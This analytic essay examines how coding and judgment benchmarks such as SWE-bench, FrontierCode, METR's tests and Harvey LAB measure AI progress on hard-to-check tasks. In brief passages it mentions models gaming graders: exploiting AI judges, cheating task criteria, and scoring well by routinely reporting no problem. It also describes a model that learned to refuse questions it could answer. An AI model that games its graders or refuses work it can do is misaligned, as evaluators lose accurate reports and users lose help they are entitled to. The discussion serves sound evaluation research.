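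Overly strict tests result naturally from how such benchmarks are made. The person who fixed the bug wrote the tests to check that particular fix, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and had no reason to allow for every other fix.

These errors can raise a model's score as well as lower it. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and failed the rest would score about 70%. The leading models reached 80.3%, so at least 10 points must have come from broken tasks. Some of those points may come from incomplete fixes that passed weak tests, and others from guessing or remembering details of the original fix.

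METR had found far less of this problem on SWE-bench Verified. Among the 27 issues for which its maintainers reviewed failed changes, the tests had rejected a good change in only one. But with so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The two groups also counted different things. METR counted good changes that the tests rejected, while OpenAI counted faulty tasks, which can still pass some good solutions.

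### Writing down what a maintainer would reject

A more ambitious approach is to build a grader that predicts the maintainer's verdict. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers created 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote criteria that a change must meet before they would merge it.

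Some criteria are *blockers*, meaning that a maintainer would reject any change that fails one. Such a change scores zero. Otherwise, a change's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Suppose that correct behavior is a blocker worth 5 points, leaving unrelated files alone is a blocker worth 2, and readability and precise data types are non-blockers worth 2 and 1. A working change that is hard to read but meets the other criteria scores 8 out of 10. A readable change that rewrites an unrelated file scores zero. As in Yu and colleagues' rubrics for images, good marks elsewhere can't make up for a serious failure.

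To test the criteria, each task's author tried to get a passing score with a wrong or lazy solution, and Devin looked for more ways to cheat. The author also wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference, to see whether the criteria would reject it, and four solutions of varying quality, to check that the scores spread out. An experienced developer and a Cognition researcher then reviewed the task.

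These are sensible precautions, but there is little evidence that they worked. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than other benchmarks, but they describe these errors in one place as only bad solutions that pass and in another as all misclassified solutions. They also don't report the most direct check, which would be to have maintainers review the models' changes without seeing the scores and then compare the maintainers' verdicts with the benchmark's. METR's study design could be used for this.

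Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses the same method on larger tasks from more projects, with 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on *thoroughness*, meaning whether the code meets requirements that a programmer should infer. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one function and a similar function has the same bug, a thorough programmer fixes both. The table shows some of the models' scores on both versions.

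| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison. The share of the model's changes that passed must be at least as high as the score, because passing changes usually lose some marks on non-blockers, so 49.1% isn't the share that maintainers would merge. If passing changes earned 90% of the marks on average, about 55% of the changes would have passed.

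FrontierCode's standard may also be higher than the one maintainers apply in practice, so a change that fails it might have passed an ordinary review. In 80% of the 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers had found subtle faults in the merged code. One automated audit found a security hole in merged code.

Cognition also competes on its own benchmark. It trained SWE-2 from the open model Kimi K3 and advertises SWE-2's score on version 1.1 in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). In the table, SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and by 6.2 on the new one. Its advantage therefore doesn't seem to come from fitting the old tasks, though it could still come from fitting Cognition's way of writing criteria.

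Scores on FrontierCode and test-based benchmarks are also hard to compare. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode. The FrontierCode score appears to come from the benchmark's 50 hardest tasks, so much of the difference may be due to harder tasks rather than maintainers' higher standards.

### Which qualities of code a grader can score

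FrontierCode uses programs, tests and AI judges because some qualities of code are harder to score than others. The table lists six of these qualities, from easiest to hardest.

| Quality | Usual check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Style rules | A program that applies the rules | Anything the rules don't cover |
| Speed | A timer | Slow cases outside the test |
| Behavior | Tests | Inputs nobody tried |
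| Readability | An AI judge or a reviewer | Differences between readers |
| Fit with the design | Limits on what may change, plus an AI judge | Plans nobody wrote down |
| Ease of later change | A reviewer's prediction | Changes nobody expected |

Style rules are the easiest to score automatically because the written rule fully defines what is acceptable. If a project requires a certain code layout, a program can enforce it perfectly, and a model can run the same program before submitting its work.

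Timing code is also easy, but somebody has to choose what to time. One task in the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, which Cognition quotes, asks for a faster version of a program that compares networks. The grader times it on several pairs of random networks and requires an average speed-up of at least 5,000 times. The average is a geometric mean, which for four pairs is the fourth root of the product of their speed-ups. Speed-ups of 20,000, 20,000, 20,000 and 100 would average about 5,300, so the code would pass even though its speed-up on one pair was a fiftieth of the target. The test also doesn't measure how the code performs on other kinds of network.

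FrontierCode has a partial remedy for behavioral tests that are too strict. A language model adapts the tests to the names and wording in the solution, and the tests then run as usual. This should prevent many unfair rejections, but it also makes the verifier depend on the model's judgment. A careless adaptation could remove the requirement that the solution failed to meet.

FrontierCode checks the model's own tests by running them on the original code, where they should fail because the problem is still there. This catches tests that pass whatever the code does. But a test that calls a new function will fail on the original code because the function doesn't exist there, even if the test checks nothing useful about what the function does.

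No fixed rule determines whether code is readable. A program can count the lines in a function, but a short function isn't always easier to read than a long one. FrontierCode has an AI judge score qualities like readability against written instructions and usually treats them as non-blockers. A policy trained against that judge could learn to get higher scores in ways that don't help readers, as happened with other rubrics.

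Whether new code fits the design depends on the rest of the project. Maintainers may reject a well-written function because the project already has one that does the same job. An AI judge that can search the code could find the duplicate, but somebody would have to tell it if the maintainers planned to replace that part of the project next month. FrontierCode addresses this by having maintainers write the relevant criteria for each task. That is practical for 150 tasks, but at 40 hours each, 10,000 training tasks would take 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work for one person.

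### Testing whether code is easy to change

One FrontierCode task shows why ease of later change is the hardest to score. The model must add a helper called LOG_WARNING that prints warnings to the error stream, the channel programs use for error messages, and use it for every warning in the project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error stream. Users see the same text either way, but the change fails a blocker.

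The maintainer is objecting to a problem that the code may cause later. If somebody changes the helper to save warnings in a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. No test of the current behavior can detect this, and the objection matters only if somebody makes that kind of change. It may take years to find out whether the maintainer was right, and by then other people will have rewritten much of the surrounding code, which makes it hard to trace any trouble to the original decision.

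A delayed test could compare pairs of changes that add the same feature and pass the same tests, where maintainers accepted one and rejected the other for its design. Researchers would randomly assign the versions to programmers who don't know the verdicts, and the programmers would make the same series of later changes to both versions. The researchers would record how long each change took and how often it broke something. If the accepted versions proved no easier to work with, the maintainers' verdicts would be a poor guide to how easy code is to maintain, and so would any grader that imitated them.

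Researchers could avoid waiting years for results by starting from an old version of a project and using the changes that people later made to it. However, those changes grew out of the design that the maintainers chose, so versions with a similar design would have an advantage. A simpler alternative is to follow merged changes for a year and count those that the maintainers reverse or have to repair. This covers only changes that maintainers accepted, so it can't show whether they were right to reject the others.

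METR thought it somewhat unlikely that documentation, formatting and similar standards will matter less once AI agents maintain the code, since such standards seem useful to anyone working on a large project. It considered the possibility because agents type faster, remember more and cost less than people. A delayed test could also check this by asking a group of programmers and a group of agents to make the same later changes.

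## Which skills lag in use, and whether checkable training carries over

FrontierCode and similar benchmarks test models on tasks prepared in advance. AI companies can also observe how agents handle real work from their own staff. OpenAI published two records of such work in autumn 2026. They show that agents are much better at some kinds of work than others, but the tasks they do badly are not always the hardest to check.

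### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. It also sorts the output of the company's researchers' coding agents by type of work, measured in tokens, the word fragments in which models write. In January, most of the output was code. By August, agents were producing more of every type, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still "a minimal fraction" of the total.

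Token counts are a poor measure of how much planning agents do. Suppose an agent uses 2,000 tokens to recommend one of three experiments and 2 million to write the code for it. Planning makes up only 0.1% of its output, although the recommendation may have mattered more than the code. Better evidence comes from OpenAI, which says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. That shows researchers rarely delegate these decisions, but not how well agents would make them.

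OpenAI also measured how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome. This probably leaves out much of the work that depends most on judgment, because a badly chosen research direction, unlike a broken program, may not show any sign of failure for months.

In November, OpenAI published a second record under the same main title. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

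| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. This could produce a rise of the same size without any improvement in the agents. For example, if agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones, overall success rises from 24% to 46% when the routine share grows from 10% to 65%. However, according to the September record, researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which could mean the table understates the improvement.

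### Checkable work that agents still get wrong

The November record also shows that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

Serving code is largely checkable, because a program can test whether a new version gives the same outputs as the old one and measure how fast it runs. If a task's difficulty depended only on how easily the results can be checked, agents should be good at this work.

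One explanation is that the check falls short on two of Wei's conditions, speed and scale. Testing serving code properly can occupy many expensive chips, and some faults appear only under heavy traffic. Developers may therefore have given models little practice with such code, even though a check exists. The code must also fit a company's own systems, which a model may know little about.

The 79% may overstate how well the agent spots problems. Most training runs probably have no serious problem most of the time, so an agent could score well by usually reporting none, if OpenAI's classifier counts a correct report of no problem as a success.

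OpenAI's models also do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original test suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. People disagree about what this gap means, but the result for serving code suggests that a lack of checks explains at most part of it.

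### METR's tests of judgment

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. In METR's original data, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with new tests that include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

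One of the open-ended tasks was to design a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The two findings are compatible if an evaluation can clear METR's bar without being useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which agrees with the LMCA results.

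Models seem to be getting better at designing evaluations, but two verbal grades a year apart aren't enough to tell how quickly. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. By September, METR considered Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. These results fit the idea that judgment lags, but a single open-ended task is weak evidence for it.

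### A legal benchmark

Todd cites law, which involves a great deal of expert judgment, as an example of rapid progress. Harvey LAB, a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, tests agents on realistic legal tasks. GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. The March score is for version 1 of the benchmark, and the November score appears to be for a later version, so some of the rise may come from changes to the tasks or the scoring.

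A completion rate can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a legal task counts as complete only if the agent gets 20 separate points right. An agent that gets each point right 80% of the time completes about 1% of the tasks, while one that gets each right 91% of the time completes about 15%. The second agent makes a little under half as many mistakes as the first but completes about 13 times as many tasks.

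Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that on every measure of AI ability, a one-point gain can represent different amounts of improvement at different points on the scale, unlike a one-degree rise in Celsius, which is always the same amount of warming. If this is right, a steep curve for mathematics and a shallow one for law don't show that models are improving faster at mathematics.

Todd adds that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. This suggests lawyers find the software useful, but they may be buying it to search documents and write first drafts rather than for work that requires judgment.

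### Proofs and the rest of mathematics

Mathematicians do some work that a program can check perfectly and some that no program can check. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. It checks a proof that 2 + 3 = 5 by the same rules as a proof of a famous conjecture. Lean also can't choose the next problem, and a proof it accepts may not help readers understand why the theorem is true.

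Eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medalist Martin Hairer, made much the same distinction in *First Proof*, a test of AI systems from February 2026. They published ten questions that they had answered in their own research, but had not yet released the answers. They pointed out that the test covered only the last and best-defined stage of research, when the question and the framework are settled and only the proof is missing.

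Models have become much stronger at proofs since then, but even a model that could prove every provable statement would still need some way to decide which ones to try.

Lean can't check how useful a theorem is or how well a proof is explained, but both can be partly measured. A library of Lean proofs records which theorems later proofs rely on, so a program could count how often mathematicians reuse each one. To compare two explanations of a proof, researchers could give each to a different group of students and see which group solves more related problems. But reuse takes years to appear, and a model rewarded for it could raise its count by breaking one result into dozens of small lemmas that depend on each other. Counting reuse would also favor theorems that help with existing problems over those that open a new subject.

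### The argument that progress will stall

People draw different conclusions from this uneven record. One position is that AI will stop improving, or improve much more slowly, wherever work is hard to check. The argument runs as follows:

1. Recent gains come mostly from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.
2. Many valuable tasks have no fast and reliable check.
3. Skill at checkable tasks carries over only weakly to these other tasks.
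4. Rubrics and AI judges can't make up the difference.
5. So progress will slow or stall on hard-to-check tasks, which will hold back any larger project that depends on them.

The first premise is plausible for mathematics and coding, although models have also gained from more text and human feedback. The second is clearly true. The fourth is partly true. Models learn to exploit AI judges, but training against an AI judge has also produced stories that professional annotators preferred. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise, which has the least direct evidence.

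The conclusion also combines two claims of very different strength, that judgment can be a bottleneck and that progress will come close to a stall. If judgment takes up 20% of the time in a research project and agents do everything else instantly, the project can go at most five times faster. OpenAI similarly says that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. But a fivefold speed-up would still be enormous, so a bottleneck doesn't imply a near-stall. Newsroom America mentions a METR study from November that found AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

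Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has expressed a much milder version of the worry. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said some uncertainty remained, even over long periods, about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. But he was almost certain that AI would learn to do such tasks, partly because skills already seemed to carry over from tasks that are easy to check. He therefore accepts the second premise but not the third.

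### Todd's argument for a short lag

In December 2026, Todd replied that the first position confuses being worse at something with not improving quickly. He is right to distinguish the two. For example, agents' 25% success rate on serving code measures their current level but doesn't measure how fast it is rising. Todd believes models are only a couple of years behind on harder-to-check tasks.

The first premise is that hard-to-check skills are improving quickly wherever anyone measures them. Besides Harvey LAB, Todd cites LMCA, TasteVal and steadily rising votes for AI creative writing on the comparison site Text Arena. Todd also cites a New York Times quiz in which readers preferred AI text to passages by famous authors more than half the time. However, Todd allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills.

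These examples don't all measure the quality in dispute. Text Arena and the newspaper quiz record the preferences of the public, which can differ greatly from those of trained readers. Todd also reports that about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated and that they bring in about 10% of revenue. On those figures, the average such book earns about 44% as much as the average other book. These books have a real market, but their sales are better evidence of how cheap they are to produce than of how good they are.

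Like the benchmarks behind Wei's law, Todd's charts cover only skills that somebody has found a way to measure. Other skills could be improving more slowly, and the charts would look the same.

Todd's second premise is that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on less checkable tasks but take longer. This is persuasive when the check is slow or its errors are random, because developers can wait longer or collect more verdicts. It is less persuasive when the grader makes systematic errors, because more training against it can make the model's work worse.

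The third premise is that skills carry over from more checkable tasks to less checkable ones, the opposite of the first position's third premise. The improvements Todd lists are consistent with this premise, but they could have other causes.

From these premises, Todd concludes that four more years of current trends would probably make AI superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks. More efficient learning algorithms could get there much sooner, and Todd thinks that finding them is probably a checkable task. Developers can indeed measure how much computing power a new algorithm needs to reach a given score. But they would measure this mainly on tests that are easy to score, so an algorithm that learns mathematics ten times faster might not learn editorial judgment any faster.

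### Learning by choosing

A third position is that the lack of external rewards isn't the main obstacle to taste. On this view, what matters more is how much control a model has over what it explores. The argument has these steps:

1. People acquire literary and scientific taste from feedback that is incomplete and often wrong. They develop an inner sense of quality, which outside feedback only has to keep on course.
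2. Training improves the abilities that a learner actually uses to produce the rewarded work.
3. A language model spends most of its training predicting text that it had no part in choosing. During reinforcement learning, it mostly carries out tasks that somebody else picked.
4. Later training can't easily build abilities for which early training left no basis.
5. So models need to choose their own questions and pursue them to the end, starting as early in training as possible.

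Supporters illustrate the second premise with an experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. Two kittens saw the same surroundings, but one walked around while the other rode in a gondola. Only the kitten that walked learned to guide its movements normally by sight. The other didn't reach out its paws when the experimenters lowered it, and it didn't avoid steep drops.

The first premise holds for random errors but not for consistent ones. Yue and Vance's model, for example, learned to refuse questions it could answer, because the judge kept rejecting one kind of correct answer.

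The second premise is probably too strong if it means that passive learning can't produce taste. The models that Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned only learned to predict authors' text, yet trained readers slightly preferred the models' passages to human ones. Supporters of the third position could reply that they are most interested in the taste that leads to breakthroughs, not in imitation, and that this taste includes the ability to reject what everyone else in a field believes. This is much harder to test, because an expert panel would tend to mark such disagreement as a mistake.

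A version of the kitten experiment could test the position. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same series of research projects. The first copy would choose each project and experiment, while the second would see the same projects and results without making the choices. Both would then propose projects in an unfamiliar field, and experts would judge the proposals blind. If the first copy did clearly better, that would show that control over exploration matters in its own right.

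### What would show real transfer

The first two positions differ on *transfer*, which is whether training on one kind of task improves performance on another. A convincing test would start with several identical copies of a model. One copy would get extra reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and no copy would get new human feedback or rubric training. Experts who didn't know which copy was which would then compare the copies' stories, research proposals or legal advice.

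Another copy of the model should get the same training with random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model this way. Its score on a mathematics test rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when the rewards were correct. Reinforcement learning can evidently bring out habits a model already has, even when the rewards contain no information. Without this extra copy, researchers could mistake such an effect for transfer from mathematics.

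The closest controlled test is *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), by Maggie Huan and colleagues. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B only on mathematics, some by reinforcement learning and others by imitating written solutions. The copies trained by reinforcement learning generalized well to other areas, while the others often lost general abilities. They also examined more than 20 existing open models and found that, for most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other areas.

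This is good evidence that transfer depends on the training method. But the other areas were mainly science questions, coding, planning and following instructions, where researchers can usually check the answers. The experiment therefore shows transfer from one checkable skill to others. It does not show whether training on mathematics makes a model better at choosing research questions or writing stories.

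The result also gives the third position some support, because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts and imitation trains it on someone else's. But control over the attempts may not explain the result, because the methods differ in other ways too. For instance, only reinforcement learning uses a reward. Neither group of copies chose which problems to work on.

DeepSeek's R1 allows a rougher comparison, between successive stages of training the same model. Earlier stages had already made R1 strong at mathematics and code. In the last stage, DeepSeek added preference-based rewards to its verifiers, and R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, the test of general helpfulness, rose by about 25 points. Skill at checkable work therefore hadn't been enough to reach the higher score. However, an AI judge scored the test, and the last stage changed several things at once.

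### Why trends across models can't settle it

Each new generation of models usually gets more checkable training, but also more human data, more rubric training and often more computing power. Any of these could be the cause when a new generation writes better stories or gives better legal advice. The following table gives invented results for four copies of a model. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which experts prefer that copy's stories to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement.

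| | No rubric training | Rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| **No checkable training** | 50% | 60% |
| **Checkable training** | 53% | 66% |

An outsider usually sees only the old model, which had neither kind of extra training, and the new one, which had both. The improvement is 16 points. Checkable training adds 3 points on its own and 6 points when the model also gets rubric training. But the outsider would see the same 16 points if rubric training had produced the entire improvement.

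Comparing ten generations of models instead of two doesn't help identify what caused an improvement if all the training ingredients increase together. The timing of an acceleration is weak evidence for the same reason. Todd notes that progress on TasteVal sped up around the start of 2026, just as AI research began to accelerate. Better transfer from checkable training could explain this, but so could new training data on running experiments, or larger models.

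Only developers can easily fill in the missing cells of the table, because they have the intermediate versions of their models and know what went into each. They would also need experts to make more than 1,000 blind comparisons for each kind of work to tell a 3-point gain from chance.
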